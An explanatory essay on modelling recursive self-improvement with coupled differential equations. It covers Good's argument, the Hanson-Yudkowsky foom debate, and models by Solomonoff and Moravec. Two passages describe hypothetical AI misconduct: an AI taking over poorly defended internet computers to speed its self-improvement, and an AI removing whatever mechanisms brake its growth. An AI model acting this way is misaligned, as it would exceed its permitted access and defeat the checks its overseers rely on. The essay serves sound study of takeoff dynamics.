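# Modelling recursive self-improvement with coupled differential equations, and why the predictions are imprecise

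## Self-improvement as a feedback loop and as an equation

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to make more capable AI systems, which then help more. People may still do some or nearly all of the work. The process has already begun in a modest way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists AI systems that found better algorithms for training neural networks, worked out a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped to write code for new AI systems. Since the 1980s, computer scientists and later economists have used equations to quantify an older argument about this process, modelling how fast AI would improve if it took over more of the research.

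### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most later writers date it to 1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, gives the best-known form of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He had already sketched the argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where a good enough machine starts designing a better one and an "explosion" follows.

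The definition supports the first step. If people built the machine and it is better than people at building machines, it should be able to build something better than itself. But the definition does not establish how much better. Good's argument requires each design step to make the next one at least as productive, and he does not say so. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called this missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

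He also showed how it might fail. Suppose a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, as Good said, but none gets more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. With a steady 10 per cent gain at each step, intelligence more than doubles by the eighth step. There may also be an upper limit to intelligence, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers.

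Chalmers thinks the argument still works, because the premise only needs to hold for one kind of system over a limited number of steps, say a hundred, rather than for all systems indefinitely, provided those steps add up to something far beyond human ability. This premise is much easier to believe, but it is still a claim about how research works, which Good's definition cannot settle.

### What a rate equation states

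A differential equation gives the speed at which a quantity changes. In the kind that matters here, which we can call a rate equation, that speed depends on the quantity's current size. The equation doesn't directly give the quantity's value on a particular date, so we find it by starting from a known value and adding up the changes.

Call the quantity A, the capability variable. For now A stands for intelligence in Good's loose sense, as it shows itself in the ability to do AI research, and the first system in the story has A = 1. The expression dA/dt means the speed at which A is changing, in units per year. Suppose that

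dA/dt = 0.5A^2

At the start, A is growing at 0.5 a year. After a tenth of a year, A is about 1.05, and the equation gives a speed of 0.55. After another tenth, A is about 1.105 and the speed is 0.61. Each gain makes the next one come faster, which is what makes this a feedback loop. Shorter steps give a more accurate answer, and calculus gives the exact one by shrinking the steps towards zero. This is why physicists, engineers and economists use differential equations to describe feedback loops, and why, as Ord says, they are a natural first choice for modelling AI that improves AI.

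The general form replaces the 0.5 and the 2 with letters:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the initial speed, and the growth exponent p determines how the speed changes as A rises. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p, which is about 1.4 if p is 0.5, exactly 2 if p is 1, and 4 if p is 2. The exponent thus expresses Good's unstated premise as a number. If all design steps take equally long, the proportionality thesis corresponds to p = 1, where A grows by the same percentage in every period. p is below 1 if returns diminish and above 1 if they increase.

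Starting from A = 1, the solution for any p other than 1 is

A(t) = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p))

and for p = 1 it is the exponential e^(kt). With k = 0.5 a year, three values of p give three quite different histories.

| Growth exponent p | A after 1 year | A after 2 years | First doubling takes | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 1.66 years | 2.34 years | 3.31 years |
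| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 1.39 years | 1.39 years | 1.39 years |
| 2 | 2.00 | infinite | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |

After one year, the three curves are still close enough to be hard to tell apart with a rough measure of A. The difference is clearer in the last three columns, which give the time A takes to double. This doubling time lengthens when p is below 1, stays constant when p is 1, and shrinks when p is above 1. In the bottom row, each doubling takes half as long as the previous one, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The curve passes 20 after 1.9 years and 200 after 1.99.

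Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising. In the bottom row, A grows at 50 per cent a year at first, 100 per cent once it has doubled, and 200 per cent once it has doubled again. A singularity, in the mathematical sense, is a finite time at which the modelled quantity goes to infinity, and here it occurs at two years. For any p above 1, starting from A = 1, it occurs at time 1/(k(p − 1)), which increases without limit as p falls towards 1.

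A rising growth rate does not by itself imply a singularity. The two are easily confused because any p above 1 in the power-law equation produces both, but Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the power law. In his simplest illustration, a measure grows 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern holds, the measure reaches some 310 times its starting value after a year, which is explosive by any ordinary standard, but it remains finite at every later date. The rate equation dA/dt = A log(A) also gives a rising growth rate without a singularity. To infer a singularity from rising growth rates, one must also assume the power law, and nobody has shown that AI research follows one.

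### Takeoff speed

Most people want such a model to predict the takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI passes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it takes months or years. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses simple arithmetic to show how rapid the growth would have to be. Intelligence that grew by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the pace people associate with computer chips, it would still take twenty years.

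This explains the appeal of hyperbolic growth, the curve that the power-law equation produces when p is above 1. In a worked example of Bostrom's that Thorstad cites, almost all the growth comes near the end. Intelligence takes 7.5 months to double, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

### When two quantities drive each other

So far one quantity has fed back on itself, but AI research involves several changing quantities, and a model can give each its own rate equation. The equations are coupled when each quantity affects the growth of another.

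Take software quality S and hardware quality H. Better chips let researchers run more experiments, which improves the software, and better software helps engineers design chips. A crude version is

dS/dt = 0.5SH and dH/dt = 0.5SH

with both quantities starting at 1. Freeze the hardware at 1, and the software grows exponentially to 2.72 after two years. Freeze the software, and the hardware does the same. Let both move, and they rise in step, so that S always equals H and each of them obeys the equation with exponent 2. Both go to infinity at two years. Neither equation has an exponent above 1 in its own quantity; the coupling supplies the rest. A modeller who studied software research alone, with the hardware held still, could measure everything correctly and miss the explosion.

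The same effect appears in economic history, without AI. Ord describes Michael Kremer's 1993 study of population and technology over the last million years. Kremer found that the population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, and he modelled this with differential equations linking population and productivity. The absolute growth rate was therefore roughly proportional to the square of the population, so p is about 2, and such a curve has a singularity.

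### What a singularity date is good for

The most public test of a singularity date also comes from population growth. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) extrapolated the previous two thousand years of growth and found that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) refitted the curve with figures up to 2023. It also found hyperbolic growth, beginning around 1700, and its extrapolated singularity fell in 2030, close to the original date. But population growth slowed. There were 1.6 billion people in 1900 and 4 billion in 1975, and a 2019 United Nations projection has the total levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

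When von Foerster's paper came out, Time magazine reported that he did not really believe the human population would become infinite. Ord similarly doubts that anyone modelling AI expects the modelled quantity to reach infinity. He notes that physicists often read a singularity as a sign of where a model must break down and something it left out must take over. A singularity at two years therefore means that the equation will become wrong some time before then, but the equation can't be used to work out when.

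Thorstad takes this as a reason to distrust the whole exercise. He argues that an intelligence explosion needs very rapid growth that persists while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and the population case shows how readily such growth slows. Observing it for a while is no evidence that it will last. Ord replies that a hyperbola may fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability, because it rises so steeply. Both points are sound, and which matters more depends on where growth levels off. Thorstad is right for practical purposes if that happens at three times the starting value, but at a thousand times the explosion will already have happened.

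A ceiling is easy to write down. Exponential growth turns into the familiar S-shaped logistic curve if one subtracts a damping term that is tiny at first and grows faster than the rest:

dA/dt = kA − kA^2/K

When A is small the second term hardly matters. When A reaches K the two terms cancel and growth stops. Explosive growth can take the same treatment. In place of dA/dt = 0.5A^2, try

dA/dt = 0.5A^2 − 0.005A^3

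which has its ceiling at A = 100. At the start the damping removes 1 per cent of the growth. After a year and a half A stands at 3.8, against 4.0 without damping. At two years, when the undamped curve goes to infinity, the damped one is still climbing steeply; it passes 50 some three weeks later, 99 about six weeks after that, and never gets to 100. Growth is super-exponential up to A = 50, and from there the percentage rate falls.

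After eighteen months, three quarters of the way to the supposed singularity, an observer would have to judge whether the ceiling is at 100 or does not exist from the 5 per cent difference between 3.8 and 4.0. Power-law diminishing returns cannot produce a ceiling, because A eventually passes every level even with p = 0.5 or p below zero. The damping term has to come from knowledge of what would run out. Ord's candidates include the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the supply of training data. He also expects a limit on the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes.

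### How much, and when

An example from nuclear physics shows why the length of each trip around the loop matters so much. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recasts Good's thesis as a question about the returns on reinvested cognitive work. It describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies away if it leads to fewer than one. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

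The neutron level doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for people to control, because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, from the further breakdown of short-lived fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, the average number of new neutrons produced per neutron would have been below one. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought that number to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The gain per trip round the loop is the same in both cases, but the doubling times differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

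Yudkowsky uses the pile as an illustration and warns against arguing from uranium to AI. Fermi understood the physics well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would make the reaction self-sustaining, and nobody understands AI research that well. This difference is easy to overlook in the equation dA/dt = kA^p, because k and p each combine the size of an improvement with the time it takes. To set their values, a modeller has to know how much each self-modification (one completed improvement to an AI system, or to the process that builds its successor) adds to A, and when it arrives.

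## Yudkowsky's chain of optimisation steps

In late 2008, Yudkowsky tried to work out how self-improvement would end. He was debating the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly, by which Yudkowsky meant in weeks or hours, until it is far more capable than anything else around. He pictured progress as a chain of differential equations, and he thought an AI that could redesign itself would join the end of the chain to its beginning, causing progress to either stall or explode. He never wrote the equations out, and he doubted that their solutions would describe a real AI.

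### Five levels of work

In the post "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky sorts the history behind the design of a bridge into five levels, though he admits that the boundaries are partly arbitrary. The engineer who designs the bridge relies on a theory of gravity. Scientists found that theory using methods that earlier scientists had worked out, and all of them thought with brains that natural selection had built.

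| Level | What it covers | What has driven it so far |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that builds the mind | Natural selection for brains, programmers for AI |
| Cognitive | The mind's basic algorithms, such as those for vision and memory | Hundreds of millions of years of evolution, then almost no change for ten thousand years |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge of how to find things out, such as science and mathematics | Human thought about method, helped by earlier methods |
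| Knowledge | Knowing how gravity works | Thought, method and existing knowledge |
| Object | Particular problems, such as building a bridge | All of the above |

Yudkowsky treats the lower levels as integrals, or running totals. For example, knowledge today is the sum of everything that thinking and method have added so far.

The speed of optimisation depends on three things. Optimisation slope is the number and quality of improvements within reach of the present design. Optimisation resources are the computing power, sensory data and trials available for finding them. Optimisation efficiency is how well the searcher uses those resources, which depends on its knowledge and the quality of its mind. Yudkowsky gives no formula for combining the three.

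Writing a chess program doesn't change a programmer's brain, and an AI could also write one without changing its own algorithms. But suppose someone asks the AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI uses such an algorithm itself. If it finds an improvement, it can install it in itself. Work at the object level has then changed the cognitive level, and the AI does its next work with a better mind. This is what Yudkowsky means by recursive self-improvement. Ord, who traces the term to a 2001 text by Yudkowsky, uses it in the broader sense given earlier.

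Yudkowsky expected the resulting progress to be uneven. "Cascades, Cycles, Insight", which he posted a week earlier, describes several sources of sudden jumps. In a cascade, one development opens the way to a different one: farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. In a cycle, a process feeds its output back into itself, as in Fermi's reactor. An insight, such as calculus, makes many problems easier to solve. An AI might also come upon a large stock of unused resources. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky imagines an AI that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, but then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made the AI only ten times faster, the improvements would take five years instead of fifty.

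Of these, only cycles look much like the rate equation dA/dt = kA^p, but Yudkowsky noted that discoveries, unlike neutrons, are all different and hard to measure in a common unit. An AI also cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He therefore expected nothing like the reactor's steady doubling, though one might still ask, at a coarse enough level, how many further improvements each improvement triggers on average.

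### Bonds, compilers and EURISKO

Yudkowsky writes the joining of the chain as a substitution. In place of

y = F(t)

where y depends only on how much time has passed, he puts

dy/dt = F(y)

which is a rate equation.

*Sustained Strong Recursion*, from December 2008, illustrates this with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. The friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 too. His total earnings used to grow as 100,000t and now grow as 100,500t. He has used past earnings to raise his earning rate, which sounds like feedback, but he did it only once, so the graph of his total earnings is still a straight line. Suppose instead that he puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest. Now

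dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y = 0.04y

and his holdings grow exponentially, doubling about every 17 years.

Yudkowsky distinguishes a strong loop from a weak one by imagining that the friend unexpectedly receives $10,000. If the friend invests half of any money he finds, the windfall raises his earning rate and his later earnings. It makes no lasting difference if he buys $100 of bonds a year whatever happens.

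A compiler that optimises itself is like the single bond. Compilers translate source code into machine instructions, and an optimising compiler produces instructions that run faster. A programmer who runs an optimising compiler on its own source code gets a faster compiler, by perhaps 50 per cent in Yudkowsky's example. The new compiler finishes sooner but uses the same optimisation methods as the old one. If it compiles itself again, the result is the same program, so F(y) is zero after one self-modification.

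Even a program that found new methods could reach a limit on its efficiency. The discussion of *Why AI may not foom* (2013) gives the example of a program that runs at 25 per cent of the greatest possible efficiency. It can double its efficiency only twice before it reaches the maximum.

EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, got a little further. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could modify some of the rules that governed the others. By Yudkowsky's account, the modified rules worked noticeably better and made a few more modifications before progress stopped. He thought that EURISKO was far too weak to continue what its human designer had begun, and that it had used up the few improvements it could make. One commenter remembered instead that the program had never stalled, but that Lenat had tired of looking after it. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, writes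 that attempts to build a system that learns and improves itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century.

Lenat drew a different lesson from EURISKO. Hanson reports that Lenat thought AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, and so went on to build Cyc, a huge hand-coded store of common-sense knowledge. If Lenat was right, an AI that rewrote its own algorithms would still lack most of what it needed. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless and its knowledge mostly fake. He and Lenat disagreed about which level of the chain was holding the others back, and EURISKO's stall is consistent with either view.

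### Researchers who run on their own chips

The bond gives exponential growth. For something faster, Yudkowsky turns to Moore's law, which he takes as a rule that computing speed doubles every eighteen months. He chooses units in which the speed of chips is

s = e^t

Now suppose that the chip designers are themselves software running on the latest chips. The calendar no longer matters to them. What matters is subjective time, the amount of thinking and experimenting they have done, which Yudkowsky calls y. Chip speed becomes e^y, and since it also sets the rate at which subjective time passes,

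dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which has a singularity at time C. In terms of chip speed s, the model is ds/dt = s^2, the equation with growth exponent 2 from the previous section.

In Yudkowsky's account, the first doubling takes 18 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, for a total of 36 months. This assumes that the designers move to faster chips only once per doubling. If they upgrade continuously, as the differential equation implies, the total is 26 months. The predicted date therefore shifts by ten months depending on how often they upgrade, even in a toy model where we know everything else.

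Yudkowsky used the scenario to show how strong a loop can be, though he did not consider it realistic, or even very interesting, because it makes minds faster without making them smarter. If these designers had chips from six doublings ahead, they would progress 64 times as fast in calendar time. Chip designers in 2008 also used computers, but he thought that loop was weak. He guessed that the doubling time would rise from eighteen months to about nineteen if engineers at the chipmaker Intel had to work with ten-year-old computers, and fall to about seventeen if they could borrow computers from ten years in the future.

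A commenter called Jed, who had worked at Intel, thought this was wrong. Engineers there relied on physical simulations to find the slowest paths through a chip, and better simulations let them work with smaller margins. He estimated that with computers from ten years ahead, a design cycle would run hundreds of times faster. He was unsure whether the engineers could also shrink transistors sooner and conservatively assumed that they could not, so his estimate doesn't settle what would happen to Moore's law. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he hadn't known that chip design depended so heavily on simulation. The strength of the feedback was hard to guess even for an existing industry, with people who had worked in it reading the blog.

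### Stall or explode

Yudkowsky's main claim is that when the chain folds back on itself, "it should either flatline or blow up". A soft takeoff, in which AI improves at a pace people can follow, would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he compares to flying through a very narrow keyhole. He bases this on two claims about history, one about AI and one about mathematics.

Yudkowsky starts with evolution. He argues that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on brains, without any insight, and that brains improved at a steady or slightly rising rate. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are also only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. He concludes that improving brains did not bring diminishing returns, at least up to the human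 level.

But the force may not have been constant. In *New report*, a 2013 post outlining his later work, Yudkowsky himself wrote that selection pressures were probably increasing over the course of hominid history. Steady progress under rising pressure would suggest diminishing returns. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, suggested that conditions might have favoured intelligence for a while by luck, and that we notice the rapid rise because we are its result. It is also unclear what we can learn about engineering from evolution. Yudkowsky mentioned in 2008 that deliberate design might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution did not, but he called this a small loophole. By 2013 he considered the difficulty curves for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers "almost certainly different", which makes the loophole much larger.

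Yudkowsky's second historical claim is that human brains, which hardly changed, produced knowledge and technology at an exponential rate or somewhat faster. He partly retracted this in a postscript to the same post. Goods and resources have grown exponentially because people reinvest them, but he was not sure that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all of history before. The number of people thinking also rose, so the input was not constant even if each brain stayed the same.

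Goetz went further and argued that research confined to one field gives logarithmic returns, so constant progress needs exponentially growing resources. An AI that studied only how to improve itself would face the same limit. Michael Vassar, another commenter, replied that chipmaking shows the opposite, since the number of features on a chip doubles faster than the money and effort that go in. He added that returns diminish if one instead counts how many moves ahead the chips let a chess program look. Whether returns increase or diminish therefore depends on what one measures, which Yudkowsky had not specified.

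Yudkowsky's next claim is that an AI could feed its work back into its own mind. Hal Finney, a professional programmer, asked what would make a memory algorithm better. It might store things well but retrieve them badly, or give better answers more slowly, and he expected that he could improve few standard algorithms by much. Yudkowsky answered that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and could weigh such trade-offs. This addresses what counts as an improvement, but not Finney's doubt about how large the improvements could be. Yudkowsky did not expect the self-improvement loop to close fully until an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. An AI left to itself before then would stall almost immediately, so programmers would have to keep pushing it along.

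That leaves the mathematics. Yudkowsky expects the folded chain to magnify small differences, as Fermi's reactor did when its multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons per neutron, passed one. A small example helps to see when it would. Let C stand for cognition, K for knowledge and O for object-level output, and suppose that

dK/dt = 0.5C and dO/dt = 0.5K

with time in years. If C is fixed, K rises in a straight line and O roughly as the square of time. Now join the ends by adding

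dC/dt = 0.5O

All three settle into exponential growth and double every 1.4 years. If one link is a hundred times weaker, they still grow exponentially, but double every 6.4 years. So folding a chain in on itself doesn't have to produce a stall or an explosion. A stall requires the improvements to run out somewhere, as they did for the compiler, and an explosion requires increasing returns around the loop as a whole.

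Yudkowsky could reply that this example sits exactly in the keyhole because every link has constant returns. But the speed still depends heavily on k when returns vary a little. If A in the basic rate equation is the AI's ability to improve itself and k is 0.5 a year, a thousandfold increase in A takes about twenty years if p is 0.9, fourteen if p is 1 and ten if p is 1.1. The curves differ greatly in the long run, and the last one goes to infinity after twenty years, but people could keep up with all three until the thousandfold point. If k is 50 instead, the same increase takes about ten weeks, seven weeks and five weeks. Whether AI passes through the keyhole therefore depends on k as much as on p, and we can't work out k from the shape of the chain.

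Goetz asked why Yudkowsky did not just say that he didn't know what would happen, if no mathematics could predict the trajectory. Yudkowsky compared the problem to the asteroid Apophis, where predicting its exact path is a different task from estimating the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit the Earth. He argued that the timescales that suit people are a small part of all possible timescales, so an AI's trajectory will probably fall outside them.

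The comparison is useful, but it works less well for AI. Astronomers know the laws that govern an asteroid's path and the size of their measurement errors, so they can calculate how likely it is to pass through a given region. Nobody has equivalent knowledge about AI research. A small region is unlikely to be hit only if the possible paths are widely scattered, and those of AI research may not be, because it starts out with human programmers, factories and budgets, which all run on human timescales. AI research might quickly stop depending on them, but showing this would require an argument about how much of the work the AI could take over, and how soon.

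### Goetz's objection

Goetz called the stall-or-explode claim the most important and controversial part of the post. He understood the intuition, but found it convincing only if the process had no negative feedback, meaning anything that resists growth more strongly as growth speeds up. It seemed unlikely to him that there would be none.

Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out. He offered one from human affairs, in which governments and bureaucracies expand in good times and get in the way, slowing economic growth. But he attributed this to human stupidity and conflicting incentives, which an AI would not share, and asked why an AI would not "just stomp on the mechanism".

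A self-improving AI might remove a brake on its growth if it could, but Yudkowsky's favourite analogy, the nuclear chain reaction, has a brake that intelligence cannot remove. In ordinary power reactors, hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting, so a rise in power tends to bring the multiplication factor back down. Together with the control rods, this lets operators keep the factor at one for months. The right feedback makes the system settle at this value, even though the narrow gap between dying out and running away would, on its own, suggest that this is almost impossible.

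We don't know whether AI research has a strong enough brake. One suggestion in the thread was that complexity could act as one. More capable societies build more complicated systems until they can again only just manage them, and an AI might do the same. This is also speculative and has no equation behind it. In another comment, someone demanded that anyone who called an explosion almost inevitable, rather than merely probable, should produce equations "worked out with specific numbers".

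### Hanson's objection

Hanson doubted that recursion marked a break with the past. Tools have always helped people make better tools, and sometimes a group of tools improves together in what he calls a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually end quickly. He counts at most three in history that have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, and used its own tools to improve its tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. If so, a lone AI might need such a community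 too. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart was not recursive enough, because his tools sped up his engineering too little to sustain another round of improvement.

Hanson thought this answer confused two definitions of recursion. One is accelerating growth, which leaves open whether an AI that improves itself is recursive, and the other is a loop of factors that encourage each other, which can exist without any acceleration. Yudkowsky said he meant the change from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y), rather than either of these. Hanson replied that a change of equation either happens or does not, so nobody can be "not recursive enough". He also called the model "extremely stark", since it left out the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models.

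Yudkowsky's best reply was that recursion describes a difference between two versions of a system, which one can measure by intervening. For example, one could give Intel much better computers and see whether progress speeds up a lot or a little. This is a sensible test, and it allows for degrees. But it replaces the distinction between recursive and non-recursive systems with a number for the strength of the feedback. Hanson could accept that and still see AI as ordinary growth with stronger feedback.

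The substitution has a problem with units, because F gives the level of y in the original equation but its rate of change in the recursive one. We therefore learn little about AI by comparing the two. Yudkowsky told Hanson that the recursive version will be slower than the original when returns are less than proportional, but this doesn't follow from the equations as he wrote them. For example, y = √t has diminishing returns and reaches 10 after 100 units of time. The recursive version, dy/dt = √y, reaches 2,601 in the same time if y starts at 1.

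The bond example has the same problem. In y = mt, m is the yearly payment ($10 in the version in "Recursive Self-Improvement"), but in dy/dt = my, m is an interest rate. If we use 10 for both, the reinvested bond grows 22,000-fold in a year. We can avoid this mistake with bonds because we know how to convert a payment into an interest rate. Nobody knows how to convert the progress that human researchers make in a year into a growth rate for an AI that does the research itself.

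Yudkowsky also gives no functions for the five levels, no scale for cognition or knowledge, and no values for the links between them. He describes the chain as choppy, full of cascades and insights that a smooth equation would leave out. A broadly sympathetic commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* noted that he had not produced a mathematical model that could quantify the predictions. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* called it "horrifically bad" to use schematic differential equations as if they meant something.

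Yudkowsky wrote in "Hard Takeoff" that real life would include jumps, bottlenecks and bonanzas, and that recursion would amplify even small irregularities. He therefore did not believe that any mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff in numbers, and made only the qualitative prediction that an AI's progress would either level off or explode. But if small irregularities matter that much, it is also harder to be confident about which will happen, and when.

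### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky framed the problem in economic terms instead. He asked how much additional mental work a mind gets back when it invests its work in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and what happens when it invests that additional work too. He called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Larger, faster and better-designed minds may have quite different returns, and this framing lets researchers look for evidence about each.

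In the outline in *New report*, Yudkowsky counted as evidence a chess match between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and "the World", a large crowd that chose its moves together over the internet. Kasparov won, which suggests that adding more minds is a poor substitute for a better one. Yudkowsky also asked how the fossil record would look if returns on cognition had diminished, and how to correct for the fact that anyone studying the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. In 2008 he had thought the history of evolution left only small loopholes for a soft takeoff, but in this outline he treated the interpretation of that history as an open problem.

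Yudkowsky did not claim to have measured the returns. As a next step, he proposed that each side in the debate write down its return-on-investment curves and say which curves it thinks history has already ruled out. Each side would then need a curve that fits both the past and the future it expects, whether that is a soft takeoff or an explosion. If all the remaining curves had increasing returns, that would be good evidence for acceleration, but it would not give a date, because the curves leave out how long each round takes.

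Researchers have since tried to estimate such returns from data on software progress. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude from this evidence that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

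## Early models that couple machine speed, knowledge and research

Computer scientists had been writing equations since 1985 for much the same loop that Yudkowsky described in 2008, in which chip designers run on the chips they design. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) collects these models alongside others from economics and demography. Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity", including accelerating change, technology that speeds up its own development, and progress that becomes infinite at a finite date. He thought few people, if any, found the third plausible. He classed the models of Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec under all three, and Ray Kurzweil's under only the first two.

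### Solomonoff's artificial computer scientists

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts the clock when machines can do research about as well as people. C is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and it equals 1 when there are only people. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and E is the yearly spending on machine researchers. If E is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. The two coupled equations (with some of his letters changed) are

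dC/dt = Ex and d(ln x)/dt = aC

The first says that the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper. The second says that the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff took the cost of computing to halve every four years with people alone, which makes a equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. Once the machines have doubled the community, the cost halves every two years. Combining the equations gives

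dC/dt = a(C^2 − 1)/2 + E

The square comes from coupling the two original equations, neither of which contains one, just as it did earlier with software and hardware. It sends C to infinity at a finite time for any positive E. Solomonoff gives that time as 4.62 years if E is 1, 11.11 years if it is 0.1 and 21.51 years if it is 0.01. (Solving the equation exactly gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4.) Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the time less than five times as long, because it depends more on falling prices than on the budget.

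With E at 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double. It reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years, and a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity. Near the end, C follows the power law with a growth exponent of 2 and x with an exponent of 1.5, so the exponent depends on which of the two we call capability.

Solomonoff also put dates on the model. He guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion dollars. Repeated halving would reduce this to 100 million dollars by 2025, and if ten million dollars were spent each year from 2025, the model would reach infinity in about 2036. He remarked that infinity was "a bit high", but thought the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold in those eleven years.

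In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff wrote that his hardware estimate might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. At his rate of halving, this alone would delay the start by six to thirteen years. He also thought he had overestimated the machine size needed to match the community, perhaps by an even larger factor, because the parts of one large machine can share ideas in far more detail than scientists can by talking. The two errors would partly cancel, but he couldn't say by how much. A larger uncertainty is when the model's timeline would begin, because he thought that machines of this kind would probably need a general theory of problem solving, which he expected to take between 1 and 50 years to arrive.

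He also doubted the infinity itself. Computing had become cheaper only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could foresee several more, but beyond those he had only faith that the past pattern would continue.

Ord gives a simpler version of the model, without the money or the human researchers. In this version, AI does all the work behind Moore's law, so the doubling times halve as they did for Yudkowsky's chip designers, from two years to one year to six months and so on, for a total of four years. Solomonoff's own paper gives only the drop from four years to two. The series makes it easier to see the assumption that a new generation of chips can arrive after an arbitrarily short wait.

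### Moravec's weaker assumptions

Moravec, a roboticist, wanted to know how much the model depends on Moore's law. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he writes W for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, in units that make all the constants equal 1. He first assumes that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so V = e^W, and then compares three possibilities for who does the research.

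If a constant number of people do it without help, knowledge grows steadily and V = e^t, which is Moore's law. If computers do all of it, then dW/dt = V. This is the equation Yudkowsky later used for his chip designers, and it leads to infinity. Moravec thought a mixture most realistic, where people keep working at a steady pace and computers add more and more:

dW/dt = 1 + V, with the solution V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

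Here time runs from large negative values up to zero, when V becomes infinite. For most of that time the curve is almost the same as Moore's law. Computers do as much research as people when V reaches 1, and V becomes infinite exactly one doubling time later, measured at the rate people achieved alone. That is four years by Solomonoff's figure and eighteen months by Yudkowsky's.

Moravec then called the assumption V = e^W "surely too optimistic". It suits independent inventions whose effects multiply, such as a faster sorting method and a better circuit technology. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through more knowledge takes more computation. He tried weaker links between knowledge and speed, and most of them still gave infinite knowledge in a finite time. Making speed proportional to knowledge gave only exponential growth. Making speed proportional to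 the square of knowledge, on the grounds that more knowledge might give the world both faster computers and more of them, gave W = tan(t), which is infinite at t = π/2. He had expected no infinity between V = W and V = W^2, and was surprised to find the threshold there.

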